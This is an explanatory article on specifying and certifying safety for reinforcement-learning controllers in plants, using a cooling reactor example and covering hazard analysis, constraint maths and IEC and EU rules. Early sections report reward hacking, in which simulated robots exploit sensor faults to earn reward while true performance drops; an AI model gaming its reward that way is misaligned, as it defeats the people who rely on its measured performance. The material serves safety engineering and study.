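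Training with lost messages prepares a policy for missing readings but not for false ones. It helps if a faulty sensor detects its own fault and stops sending, but not if the sensor keeps sending a false reading of 74.

When a controller learns in use, a bad reading is also a bad training example. The temperature forecaster in Ali and colleagues' system learns every five minutes. Five checks filter out missing and impossible readings and limit how far one cycle can change the network, so the team argues that a single corrupt reading can't do lasting damage. A stuck sensor is a harder case because it supplies 288 bad readings a day, which may all push the network the same way.

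A controller can earn reward from a sensor fault during training. Laidlaw and colleagues used a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, but standing at a sprinkler makes every tomato appear watered. Rewarding the robot for tomatoes that appeared watered lowered its median true score from 5.86 to 2.35. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated walking robot that could earn a bonus by corrupting a sensor also did worse at its real task than one trained without the bonus.

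### Unsafe exploration

Training in a simulator keeps most dangerous trials away from real equipment. But if a policy continues to explore after release, trying actions to see what reward they bring, it puts the people around it at risk. A car that makes ten decisions a second and chooses at random in 1% of them would take a random action every ten seconds on average.

Ali and colleagues had no permission to explore in the hotels, so their controller learns each night only from recorded data. This avoids dangerous trials, but the records contain little evidence about actions that nobody has taken. A fixed rule also lets each valve command change by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, so a shut valve takes 50 minutes to open fully. That delay may cause some discomfort in a hotel room, but the same limit would be a hazard on an emergency cooling valve.

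Training under network faults doesn't make exploration safer, and on real equipment it could increase the danger, because a random command might stay in force if the message correcting it is lost.

### Drift during online learning

A controller that keeps learning after it passes its tests can gradually change until it would no longer pass them. Ali and colleagues' system makes up to 10,000 updates a night. It scores the new policy on recorded Sundays that were not used in training, and it can restore an earlier version. During training, it penalises the new policy for choosing different actions from the current one.

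That penalty limits each step, but its reference point moves whenever a new policy takes over. If the valve setting shifts one percentage point in the same direction every night, it will have moved 30 points after a month. Ali and colleagues also measure the distance from the building's original controller, which should make this gradual change easier to notice.

Freezing the policy prevents this drift, but the plant can still change. Someone has to decide whether drift in the policy or change in the plant is easier to detect and correct.

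Training with network faults won't keep later updates safe, but the network does affect learning. If a command gets lost, the learner may link the result to an action that never happened. Ali and colleagues avoid this by recording the command that the valve executed.

### A goal that matched the reward only in training

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the policy learns to pursue something that merely coincided with it during training.

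Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded for reaching a loading bay, and every bay in the simulator has a yellow floor. A policy that heads for yellow floors earns the full reward. In the real warehouse, yellow paint marks the danger area around an industrial robot arm. The delivery robot drives there smoothly, avoiding every obstacle. It can still navigate in the new building but goes to the wrong place, so a monitor that checks only for smooth driving would miss the problem. If the policy is frozen at release, it can't learn from later rewards to correct the mistake.

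To expose the error, designers have to separate things that usually occur together. In Imrie and colleagues' simulated delivery task, the positions of the vehicle, the goal, the obstacle and the unsafe zones are random, so a policy can't succeed by always driving to the same spot. Random positions wouldn't help with the yellow floors, however, because every bay would still be yellow. The designers would have to vary the floor colour too, and varying the network's delays wouldn't do that.

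### Deliberate manipulation

An attacker can cause many of the same failures on purpose. Wang and colleagues report that attackers can manipulate the data, the observations or other interfaces, and that the resulting error can spread through prediction and planning to an unsafe action, as an accidental error can. Investigators still need to distinguish attacks from accidents to find the cause.

Engineers can often estimate how frequently random faults will occur. The risk from an attacker is harder to estimate, because an attacker may choose the worst moment or cause several faults at once. Training a controller with random message delays and losses offers little protection against attacks, because deliberate interference may not resemble either.

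### How the causes combine

Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. Its internal model loses track of the obstacle and predicts a clear path, so the robot drives on. By the time it detects the mistake, a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little room to stop. With a faster response, the robot might have recovered.

Late data can also hide a shift. Suppose the policy was trained on a liquid that warms by 3 degrees a minute at full power, and the tank now holds one that warms by 4. If the latest reading is three minutes old and the heater has been at full power since then, a policy trained for delays would in effect add 9 degrees to the reading, but the liquid has gained 12. With a ten-minute delay, the error would grow from 3 degrees to 10.

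Learning to cope with delay makes a policy rely more on what it learned about the process in training. If the process has since changed, that knowledge is wrong, and a longer delay makes the error larger.

### What is specific to reinforcement learning?

Conventional controllers also suffer from wrong specifications and bad sensors. With a stuck thermometer, a simple thermostat will overheat a tank just as a neural network will. The National Academies cite ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for risks that arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities. These problems can occur without machine learning, but RL changes how they arise and how easily engineers can find them.

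| Problem | Typical conventional controller | What RL adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | An engineer writes a rule that ignores pressure. | Training searches for high reward and may find ways to exploit the omission. |
| Wrong model | Engineers usually tune the controller on the real equipment. | Xu and Tran note that RL controllers typically lack this step. |
| New conditions | Engineers can inspect a short rule with a few settings. | A neural network's behaviour outside its training data is hard to predict. |
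| Bad sensor | The controller takes a wrong action. | An online learner may also learn from the bad reading. |
| Experiments | Engineers choose the tests and their limits. | The learning algorithm generates trials as part of its normal operation. |
| Changes after release | Someone changes the settings. | An online learner changes its own policy. |

Training a controller to maximise reward also makes its progress harder to interpret. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy reward used in training and the true reward rose together at first, before the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. An RL team that watches only the training reward could therefore see steady improvement while the controller becomes more dangerous. To notice the change, the team has to measure hazards separately, including any that the reward leaves out. Engineers can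 also tune a conventional controller towards the wrong target, but its few settings leave much less room to exploit the mistake.

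## How are safety requirements for a learned controller written?

Before a team can measure hazards separately from the reward, it must write down which hazards matter and how much of each is tolerable. A safety requirement states this precisely enough for a test or an analysis to show whether the system meets it. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) includes a requirement that developers "maintain a balance between exploration and exploitation", which is too vague to check because it doesn't define the right balance.

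A requirement can be ambiguous even when it includes a number. Imrie and colleagues require that a delivery vehicle "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". They probably mean that at most one mission in ten may end in a collision, but the sentence could also mean that a 10% chance of avoiding a collision is enough.

### An example: cooling a reactor

Some chemical reactions give off heat and speed up as they get hotter. A safety exercise from the University of Michigan (2021) describes a reactor that makes nitroaniline at 175 °C and has a cooling jacket. If the jacket removes too little heat, the temperature rises and the reaction speeds up, giving off still more heat, a process called thermal runaway. The heat may also start a second reaction that hardly occurs at normal temperatures, as in another University of Michigan (2021) exercise, based on a reactor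 at T2 Laboratories.

Suppose an RL policy sets the cooling-water valve of such a reactor once a minute during a ten-hour batch, while a pump slowly feeds in one of the ingredients. The target temperature is 175 °C. At 185 °C, a separate protection system stops the feed and turns on emergency cooling. At 195 °C, the reaction gives off heat faster than the cooling jacket can remove it, and the vessel may rupture. These temperatures and the other reactor figures below are illustrative.

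### HAZOP: looking for deviations

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for ways a plant could depart from its intended operation. Engineers developed the method in the 1970s, according to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), and it now has a standard, IEC 61882.

The team chooses a part of the plant, notes its purpose and combines a parameter, such as flow, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to describe possible deviations. The University of Oklahoma's list of guide words also includes "early" and "late". In the University of Idaho's procedure, the team then identifies each deviation's causes and consequences, checks the existing protection and suggests improvements. Here are four deviations for the reactor's cooling water.

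| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The pump fails. | The reactor overheats. | The feed stops within 10 seconds of losing cooling flow. |
| Less flow | The policy closes the valve to save water. | The temperature creeps up. | The valve stays at least 20% open while the feed runs. |
| Late flow | The valve sticks. | Cooling starts after the reaction has sped up. | The valve reaches its commanded position within 20 seconds. |
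| More flow | The policy opens the valve fully at the start. | The reaction stalls and the ingredient builds up. | The feed stops if the temperature falls below 165 °C. |

In the last deviation, extra cooling can let the unreacted ingredient build up in the cold vessel and then react all at once when the vessel warms. This hazard is easy to miss because extra cooling sounds safe.

HAZOP relies on the team's imagination, and the number of combinations can become unmanageable. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that the method assumes problems arise only from deviations from the design intent. With a learned policy, nobody has written down the correct valve position for each minute of the batch, so the team has to define "less flow" by its effect, such as removing less heat than the reaction produces.

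### STPA: looking for unsafe control actions

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. This suits learned policies because they can cause harm even when every component works. Interactions among components that all work as designed are an increasingly important cause of losses, according to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026).

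The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to workers, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a reactor above 185 °C. They then draw the control loop and ask how each control action could cause a hazard. For "open the cooling valve", STPA's four questions give these answers:

- **Not providing the action:** the policy leaves the valve half closed while the temperature is above 180 °C.
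- **Providing it in the wrong situation:** the policy opens the valve fully in a cold reactor, so the ingredient builds up.
- **Wrong timing:** the policy opens the valve only at 194 °C.
- **Wrong duration:** the policy closes the valve again while the reactor is still too hot.

A valve can also open by the wrong amount, so the checklist in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) covers incorrect actions too.

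The analysts next look for reasons the policy might act this way. It may have an incentive to save water, or a stuck sensor may read 175 °C. Finally, they turn each unsafe action into a requirement. For the reactor, the first, third and fourth answers lead to one rule: if the temperature exceeds 180 °C, the valve must be fully open by the next minute and stay open until the temperature is below 177 °C.

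Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted STPA to neural-network policies. They divided a simulated drone's mission into phases and tested its obstacle avoidance 20 times in each condition. The drone succeeded every time in winds up to 2.25 metres per second, 95% of the time at 4.5 and 55% at 9. They concluded that it was safe in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, provided the obstacles resembled those in training.

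The test found a useful operating limit, but it doesn't show that the drone is safe within that limit. One failure in 20 runs may be far above the tolerable risk, and even 20 successes wouldn't rule out a high failure rate. A drone that crashes in one run out of seven has about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a crash. The drone also came closer than the required 0.25 metres to obstacles during the windless runs that counted as successes.

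### Five mathematical forms

Engineers often turn a written requirement into a constraint for training or testing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a penalty in the reward is weaker than a constraint, because a policy can offset the penalty with reward earned elsewhere.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares the main numerical constraints. Let C be the total safety cost of an episode (one batch, for the reactor) and s_t the state at step t.

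- **Expected cumulative cost:** E[C] ≤ d. The average cost must not exceed d. A decision process with such costs and limits is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).
- **Chance constraint:** P(s_t is unsafe at any step t) ≤ δ. The probability of entering an unsafe state during the episode must not exceed δ.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR):** CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. The average cost of the worst share α of episodes must not exceed d.
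- **Hard state constraint:** P(s_t is safe) = 1 at every step t. The system must never enter an unsafe state.
- **Temporal-logic rule:** a formula specifies which events must follow which others, and in what order.

To see the difference, suppose a batch costs 0.01 if the temperature briefly exceeds 180 °C, and 1 if it reaches 195 °C. The limit on expected cost is 0.01. Policy A briefly exceeds 180 °C in every batch. Policy B runs 99 batches perfectly and reaches 195 °C in the hundredth. Their expected costs are

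A: 1 × 0.01 = 0.01

B: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Both policies pass, but in a plant that runs 500 batches a year, B would reach 195 °C about five times a year. Other constraints distinguish the two policies.

| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.01 | Passes (0.01) | Passes (0.01) |
| Probability of reaching 195 °C at most 0.001 | Passes (0) | Fails (0.01) |
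| Average cost of the worst 10% of batches at most 0.05 | Passes (0.01) | Fails (0.1) |
| Never above 180 °C | Fails in every batch | Fails in one batch in 100 |

The violation probability in a chance constraint depends on which states count as unsafe. If the limit were 180 °C instead of 195 °C, the probability would be 1 for A and only 0.01 for B, so B would look safer even though it is the more dangerous policy.

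Engineers can also bound the probability indirectly, because the probability of entering an unsafe state is never higher than the expected number of steps spent there. Limiting the average to 0.001 unsafe minutes per batch therefore keeps the probability at or below 0.001. But this limit can reject a policy that meets the probability requirement. If one batch in 10,000 spends 20 minutes in an unsafe state, the probability is only 0.0001, but the average is 0.002 minutes, which exceeds the limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues also stress that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and note that many robot requirements, such as a maximum probability of collision, are naturally chance constraints.

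CVaR reflects how bad the worst episodes are. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) explains that value at risk, a related measure, gives only the cost at which the worst episodes begin, not how much higher their costs may go. The share α has to suit the hazard. For example, if policy B reached 195 °C in one batch in 1,000 instead of one in 100, its worst 10% of batches would average 0.01, the same as A's.

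Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the worst episodes of five standard safe-RL algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The worst 10% of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Eight of the nine results also exceeded the limit on average, so the study offers less evidence than its title suggests of policies that are safe on average but unsafe in the tail. In the ninth, the mean cost was 19 and the worst tenth averaged 139, but those policies barely performed the task. The study tests whether training can meet such limits, which is a separate question from what limit a requirement should set.

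A hard constraint is much stronger, but no one can guarantee a real plant's temperature with probability 1, because pumps and sensors fail. Such a requirement has to state its assumptions, for example that the pump works and the sensor is accurate to within one degree. Hard constraints suit the controller's own commands better, because engineers can remove forbidden actions from the policy's choices. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that this guarantees safety only if an action that avoids the violation always exists. For example, the policy can always keep the valve at least 20% open, but if the reactor is at 194 °C and heating quickly, there may be no valve position that keeps it below 195 °C.

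Temporal logic can express order and timing. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) translates STPA's unsafe actions into linear temporal logic, in which G means "always", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The reactor's cooling rule becomes

G(hot → X(full U cool))

Here "hot" means above 180 °C, "full" means the valve is fully open, and "cool" means below 177 °C. Whenever the reactor is hot, the valve must be fully open from the next minute until the reactor is cool. A batch's total cost wouldn't show whether the policy followed this rule. The rule sets no deadline for cooling below 177 °C, so a batch that stays at 184 °C for six hours with the valve fully open before cooling still satisfies it. The specification needs a separate time limit.

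### How discounting hides late harm

Many RL algorithms discount safety costs in the same way as rewards:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

With γ = 0.99, a harm at step 500 has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066. For the reactor, step 500 is eight hours and 20 minutes into the batch. If the temperature reaches 195 °C then, the cost of 1 counts as only 0.0066, so a policy that lets this happen in every batch would still meet the expected-cost limit of 0.01.

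Converting a violation rate into a discounted limit can cause the same problem. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a permitted rate of 10% into a limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, which assumes that violations are spread evenly over time. In a 600-minute batch, a policy could meet this limit while violating the safety condition in each of the last 373 minutes, or 62% of the batch. If it violated the condition every minute from the start, it could do so for only 10 minutes before exceeding the limit.

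Discounting is reasonable if early harm matters more than late harm, but a ruptured vessel is as dangerous in the ninth hour as in the first. For a batch of fixed length, the requirement can use the undiscounted cost. If the training algorithm still needs a discount, the team should check the finished policy against the undiscounted limit, as Tetteh and Fleming do in their evaluation.

### A complete specification for the reactor

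A good temperature record doesn't show what happens when the cooling water is too warm or someone installs the wrong policy. The specification therefore needs to cover such cases as well as limit overheating.

| Type of requirement | Requirement for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Hazard limit | The probability of reaching 195 °C is at most 1 in 100,000 per batch, including the effect of all protection. |
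| Operating domain | The policy controls the valve only if the cooling water is between 5 and 25 °C, the vessel holds at most 4,000 kg and the feed rate is at most 10 kg a minute. |
| Limits on actions | While the feed runs, the valve stays at least 20% open. It moves by at most 30 percentage points a minute, except above 180 °C, where it may open at full speed. |
| Detecting departure from the domain | The controller detects a departure within 30 seconds in at least 999 of 1,000 test cases, with at most one false alarm per 100 batches. |
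| Time to safe state | Within 60 seconds of the reactor reaching 185 °C, the feed has stopped and emergency cooling is at full flow. The temperature stays below 190 °C. |
| Fallback | If the policy misses two commands in a row or conditions leave its domain, a conventional controller takes over within 10 seconds and keeps the reactor below 185 °C. |
| Handover to a person | An alarm shows the operator the temperature, the valve position and the reason for the handover. The reactor stays below 185 °C for at least 20 minutes if the operator does nothing. |
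| Security | Commands from outside the control network never move the valve. Changing the policy or a temperature limit requires approval from two named engineers. |
| Logging | For every minute of each batch, the log contains the readings, the command, the actual valve position and the policy version, with clock errors below one second. |
| Control of changes | A batch can't start unless the policy, sensor settings and recipe match the versions in the latest approved test report. |

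A tester can check most of these directly, for instance by blocking two commands or trying to install an unapproved policy. The hazard limit is harder to check, because nobody can run enough real batches to observe an event that rare.

The requirements also depend on one another. The fallback takes over when conditions leave the policy's domain, so it has to work outside that domain. If the cooling water reaches 28 °C, a fallback that engineers tested only up to 25 °C can't be relied on. A fallback that holds the valve in its last position would also be unsafe if a fault occurred while cooling was low.

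Detecting when the controller has left its domain may also be difficult. A thermometer can measure the cooling water directly, but a detector that relies on machine learning makes its own mistakes. The National Academies describe the aim as catching essentially all departures with an acceptable rate of false alarms. They also recommend that a separate team write the requirements for testing, and suggest that several teams draft requirements independently. Agreement among the teams is a good sign, although teams with the same background may overlook the same hazard.

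### Who chooses the numbers, and what they leave out

The engineers who train the policy can calculate how much cooling water each limit would use or how much production it would lose, but they shouldn't decide alone how much danger other people must accept. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists government regulations, stakeholders' expectations and previous work as sources of safety constraints. For the reactor, a regulator might set the highest permitted risk to neighbours, and the company might choose a stricter limit after consulting its workers.

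The people making this choice need to see the total risk as well as the risk per batch. At a rate of one event per 100,000 batches, a reactor that runs 500 batches a year would have one event every 200 years on average, and a company with 40 such reactors would have one every five years.

A common objection is that some harms are hard to quantify. Operators who watch a policy run the reactor for years may lose the skill to run it themselves. Neighbours may worry about the plant even if nothing goes wrong. If the team includes these harms in a single measure of harm, it must decide how much worry equals one burn, and any answer would be arbitrary.

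A CMDP can avoid part of this problem because it allows several cost functions, each with its own limit, so nobody has to express worry as an equivalent number of burns. Each harm still needs a measure. To measure operators' skills, the plant could require every operator to run a simulated batch by hand every three months and keep it below 180 °C. This requirement is testable, but it is a proxy, because an operator who passes may still struggle with a real emergency at night.

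There may be no useful way to measure the neighbours' worry, but if the specification leaves it out, the policy and its designers can ignore it. The company could instead commit to consulting the neighbours before it raises the hazard limit or widens the operating domain, and to publishing its response to their objections. An auditor can check whether the company did both, but not whether the remaining worry is tolerable.

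## What must a learned controller satisfy in industrial plants?

The specification for the example reactor limits how often the vessel may reach 195 °C. The policy's role determines what the plant's engineers must do to show that they meet this limit. If the policy only sets the cooling valve and a separate system protects the vessel, most of the formal requirements apply to the separate system. If the policy decides when to stop the feed, those requirements apply to the policy, and for some neural networks there is no accepted way to meet them.

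### IEC 61508, the parent standard

The IEC wrote IEC 61508 as a basis for industry-specific standards and for direct use in industries without their own standard. Many industries now have one, so its main remaining direct uses are in products such as programmable controllers and process instruments, and in niche fields such as nuclear sites that don't generate power, according to The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*.

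The standard organises the work into a safety lifecycle. For the reactor, the engineers first describe the equipment and analyse its hazards. They then write the overall safety requirements and divide the necessary risk reduction between the protection system and other measures, such as a relief valve. After designing and installing each part, they check that the whole meets the requirements. Retraining a policy that performs a safety function counts as a change to that function, so the engineers must return to the relevant earlier phase even if the new version scores better.

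To establish conformity, the developer has to show that the work meets every relevant requirement, including those on documents and procedures, even if the failure rate is low. The draft third edition adds minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess the work, which limits how far the team that trained a policy can judge it alone.

The draft also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function needs and the systematic capability of the parts that perform it. Systematic capability, rated from 1 to 4, is the level of confidence that a component is free of systematic faults, based on how it was developed. If a computer with a capability of 3 runs a policy whose own capability nobody has established, the function as a whole can't qualify for SIL 3.

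### How IEC 61511 separates control from protection

IEC 61511 adapts the parent standard to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. It separates the basic process control system, which keeps production on target, from the safety instrumented system, which brings the plant to a safe state when something goes wrong.

In the reactor, the policy is part of the control system. It reads one thermometer and moves the cooling valve. The protection system has its own thermometer, its own computer and its own valve in the feed pipe. At 185 °C, it closes that valve and starts the emergency cooling. If the two systems shared a thermometer and it stuck at 175 °C, the policy would not increase the cooling as the reactor heated up, and the protection system would never act.

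Under IEC 61511, analysts can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good its record. If they expect the learned controller to fail more often than that, they must use a higher rate.

The choice of rate affects how reliable the protection system must be. The reactor may reach 195 °C in at most one batch in 100,000, or 0.005 times a year at 500 batches a year. Suppose the policy lets the temperature reach 185 °C once in ten years, and only the protection system then stands between the reactor and 195 °C. The protection may fail on demand with a probability of

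0.005 / 0.1 = 0.05

This is within SIL 1. If the policy instead lets the temperature reach 185 °C four times in five years, the permitted probability is 0.005 / 0.8 = 0.00625, which requires SIL 2. A policy that runs closer to the limit to save a little cooling water could therefore force the company to buy a better protection system.

A policy can also make the protection less effective without altering it. If the policy cools too much early on and unreacted ingredient builds up, closing the feed valve at 185 °C may not keep the temperature below 195 °C. The engineers who designed the trip may have assumed that stopping the feed would stop the reaction, but the built-up ingredient would keep reacting.

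The hazard analysis therefore has to include the policy even though the policy has no SIL. The analysts need to know how often the policy will trigger the protection, and which plant states it could cause that the protection can't handle.

### Why most industrial RL is on the control side

RL is most useful where a controller has to trade off several goals over time, such as energy use against product quality. A safety function is usually simpler. The reactor's trip compares a temperature with 185 °C, and replacing that comparison with a neural network would make the trip harder to verify and no more accurate.

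The existing standards also discourage such a replacement. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, states that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. A company avoids most of this problem if it puts the policy underneath an existing protection system and the hazard analysis still holds.

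Some safety functions are difficult to write as simple rules. A mobile robot in a warehouse may have to recognise a person who is partly hidden behind a pallet, and no one can specify what a person looks like in pixels. BSI, the British standards body, gives autonomous mobile robots as an example of safety-critical systems that are starting to use AI. It also notes that the general functional safety standards don't fully cover such systems, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt AI.

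### The usage levels of TR 5469

TR 5469 is a first attempt to fill that gap, though it contains only guidance and no requirements. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft, lists the three uses of AI it covers: AI inside a safety function, AI-controlled equipment with a conventional safety function, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Most industrial RL falls into the second category.

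The report gives an example classification with two parts, a usage level and a technology class. The usage level describes how the AI could affect safety. The reactor examples below are illustrative.

| Level | Where the AI is | Example for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | A policy decides when to stop the feed. |
| A2 | In the safety system, but without making such decisions | A network looks for signs of a fault in the protection system's thermometer. |
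| B1 | Only in the development of a function that can make automated decisions | Engineers use RL to search for a good trip rule, then program the rule conventionally. |
| B2 | Only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A program helps to design a display that warns the operators. |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A policy sets the cooling valve and so affects how often the protection system acts. |
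| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A policy plans deliveries on a computer that has no connection to the reactor. |

ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system. The cooling policy does this, so it matches level C even though the protection system is separate. To claim level D, the engineers would have to show that segregation and limits on the policy's behaviour prevent any effect on the safety function. They might design the protection to cope with the worst possible sequence of valve commands, repeated in every batch.

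Level C is also limited to AI whose failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If the reactor had no protection system and relied on the policy to stop a runaway, the policy would be performing the safety function and would belong at level A1, however it was labelled on the plant's diagrams.

### The technology classes

The technology class describes how well engineers can check the AI with known methods.

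- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** the existing standards aren't enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** the existing standards aren't enough, and no known methods can make up the difference.

The existing standards apply to class I at every usage level. For class II at levels A1 to C, developers combine those standards with additional requirements. For class III at the same levels, the Bureau of Indian Standards' text offers no solution because no suitable methods were known when it was published. At level D, the AI can't affect the safety function, so the existing standards are sufficient for all three classes.

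The table in TR 5469 allows learning in use only at level D. At levels A1 to C, all learning has to take place during development. For example, if a cooling policy updates itself every night and affects how often the protection system acts, it is at level C and falls outside the scheme, even though it performs no safety function. The company could freeze the policy and release tested updates, or strengthen the protection until it can justify level D.

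KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, criticised the scheme while it was still in draft. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, it points out that the usage levels ignore the actual risk of the whole system. A policy that stops a small conveyor and one that stops the feed to a reactor would both be at level A1, although a failure of the second could kill far more people. The criticism is fair if someone uses the levels to measure danger, but developers still have to determine a SIL from the hazard analysis, so the overall assessment does account for the severity of an accident.

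KAN's other criticism, that the technology class depends only on compliance with present or future standards, is harder to answer. The class reflects the state of standardisation as well as the technology, so an unchanged policy could move from class III to class II when a committee accepts a new test method.

### Which class is a deep RL policy?

A policy running on a computer consists of several elements that may belong to different classes. Engineers can use the usual methods to review the software library that multiplies the network's numbers, so that part can be class I. TR 5469 describes deep learning models as "more likely" to be in class II or III. It doesn't assign a class to RL policies specifically, so developers have to argue for one.

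The reactor policy could plausibly be class II. It has few inputs, such as temperature, flow and fill level, each with a known range. It is frozen, its only output is a valve position, and its requirements are specific enough to test. A policy that controls a mobile robot from camera images is much closer to class III, because its developers cannot list the possible inputs or state precisely the right action for each.

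Engineers can sometimes move a policy towards class I by studying it and rewriting what it has learned as a short conventional rule. For example, if the policy mostly opens the cooling valve in proportion to how fast the temperature is rising, they can program that relationship directly and review it like any other software. However, the rule is a new controller and may perform worse in situations where the network did something more complicated.

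To justify class II, TR 5469 divides the creation of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage, developers decide which properties they need, choose methods to achieve them and set criteria for accepting the result. Here is how this might look for the reactor.

| Stage | Desired property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
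| Acquiring data | The simulated batches resemble real ones. | Compare the simulator with records from 200 batches. | Temperatures agree within 1 °C for 99% of the time. |
| Learning | A higher reward doesn't come from a hotter reactor. | Measure the time above 180 °C separately from the reward. | The time stays below the limit in batches that were not part of training. |
| Producing outputs | The policy opens the valve when the reactor is hot. | Feed it every combination of readings on a fine grid. | It follows the cooling rule in every combination. |

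RL controllers need particular attention while they are learning. TR 5469 covers reward hacking and suggests that an independent system check the policy's rewards. It also warns that a system that explores by trying random settings on a dangerous process, without being properly disconnected from it, may be at least as risky as a robot exploring a room.

Even if a controller passes the checks in the table, gaps may remain. Testing on a grid doesn't guarantee how the controller will behave at readings between the grid points, and the criteria depend on the judgment of the people who chose them.

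### Why conventional software checks fall short

TR 5469 gives several reasons why the usual methods of checking software don't transfer well to learned models. An engineer can trace each line of a conventional program back to a requirement, but in a learned model the training data take the place of a detailed specification, so there may be no part of the network that corresponds to "open the valve above 180 °C".

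Safety measures inside the network are also difficult to separate. If the team adds simulated batches with a sticking valve to teach the policy to respond to this fault, the extra training may also change how the policy behaves when the cooling water is warm. The team therefore has to repeat the tests for all the other hazards, whereas in conventional software it might be able to limit the change to one module.

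Standard measures of test coverage are also less useful. Testers of conventional software often check that their tests have executed every line or branch. A simple neural network runs the same calculations for every input, so a single test could execute all its code and leave almost all its behaviour untested.

Tests in simulation can cover many more situations than tests on the plant, but the simulator itself then needs checking. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text lists four questions about it:

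- Is it suitable for the purpose of the test?
- Can it reveal the relevant faults?
- Does its software correctly implement the underlying equations?
- Do its results match the real world closely enough?

A simulator may do well on the third question and badly on the fourth. For example, its program may correctly implement a reactor model that leaves out the heat stored in the vessel's walls.

Physical tests remain necessary even with a good simulator. Egawa and Mariani cite the effect of hardware delays on feedback loops as an example of something difficult to simulate. A team that trained its reactor policy with simulated delays should therefore still measure how the real valve, sensors and network behave together.

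### The third edition of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. According to the IEC project listing, the final vote on the third edition's general requirements closes on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition's treatment of AI builds on the classes in TR 5469.

The IEC's 2025 draft of part 1 applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't cover class III software. According to a note, SILs can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. Under this wording, a company could run a class III policy on a SIL 3 computer, but it couldn't claim SIL 3 for the policy's decisions.

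The draft of part 3, which covers software, is less clear. The scope that the IEC circulated for comment lists classes I, II and III together in an item that appears to be missing some words. Taken literally, the item would include class III. Part 1 makes the requirements of TS 22440 a condition for class II, but the scope of part 3 only refers to TS 22440 in a note, for further details. Developers would be unwise to rely on part 3's looser wording, because part 1 is more specific and agrees with TR 5469, which has no adequate methods for class III.

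In its summary of the changes in the final text of part 1, the IEC mentions the software technology classes but not the conditions attached to them. It also says the new edition's requirements in this area are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, plus references to outside guidance. The third edition will therefore specify where class II software belongs but leave most of the detailed requirements to TS 22440.

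BSI says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing that specification. The German standards body DIN, in its project notice *Artificial intelligence*, describes part 1 as requirements on methods, processes and architectures, for use with the relevant functional safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when a round of voting or comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

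Until TS 22440 is complete, a developer of a class II policy can use IEC 61508 where it fits and TR 5469 as guidance for the rest. An independent assessor can judge whether the resulting argument is convincing. But a certificate worded only as "complies with IEC 61508" needs careful reading, because it might cover only the computer and the conventional software around the policy.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

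Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, Regulation 2023/1230 sets legal requirements for machinery from 20 January 2027, including some on "self-evolving behaviour". The regulation would apply to an industrial robot or a packing machine, for example, while a chemical reactor's vessel mostly comes under the EU's law on pressure equipment.

The strictest rules apply to safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions. The manufacturer must involve an independent body in approving such a component. The same applies to machinery with an embedded system of this kind, but only for that system. A policy that only speeds up a packing machine doesn't trigger this rule if a conventional system performs the safety functions.

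Other requirements cover control systems with self-evolving behaviour more generally. The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. For safety software, the system must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these data available for a year.

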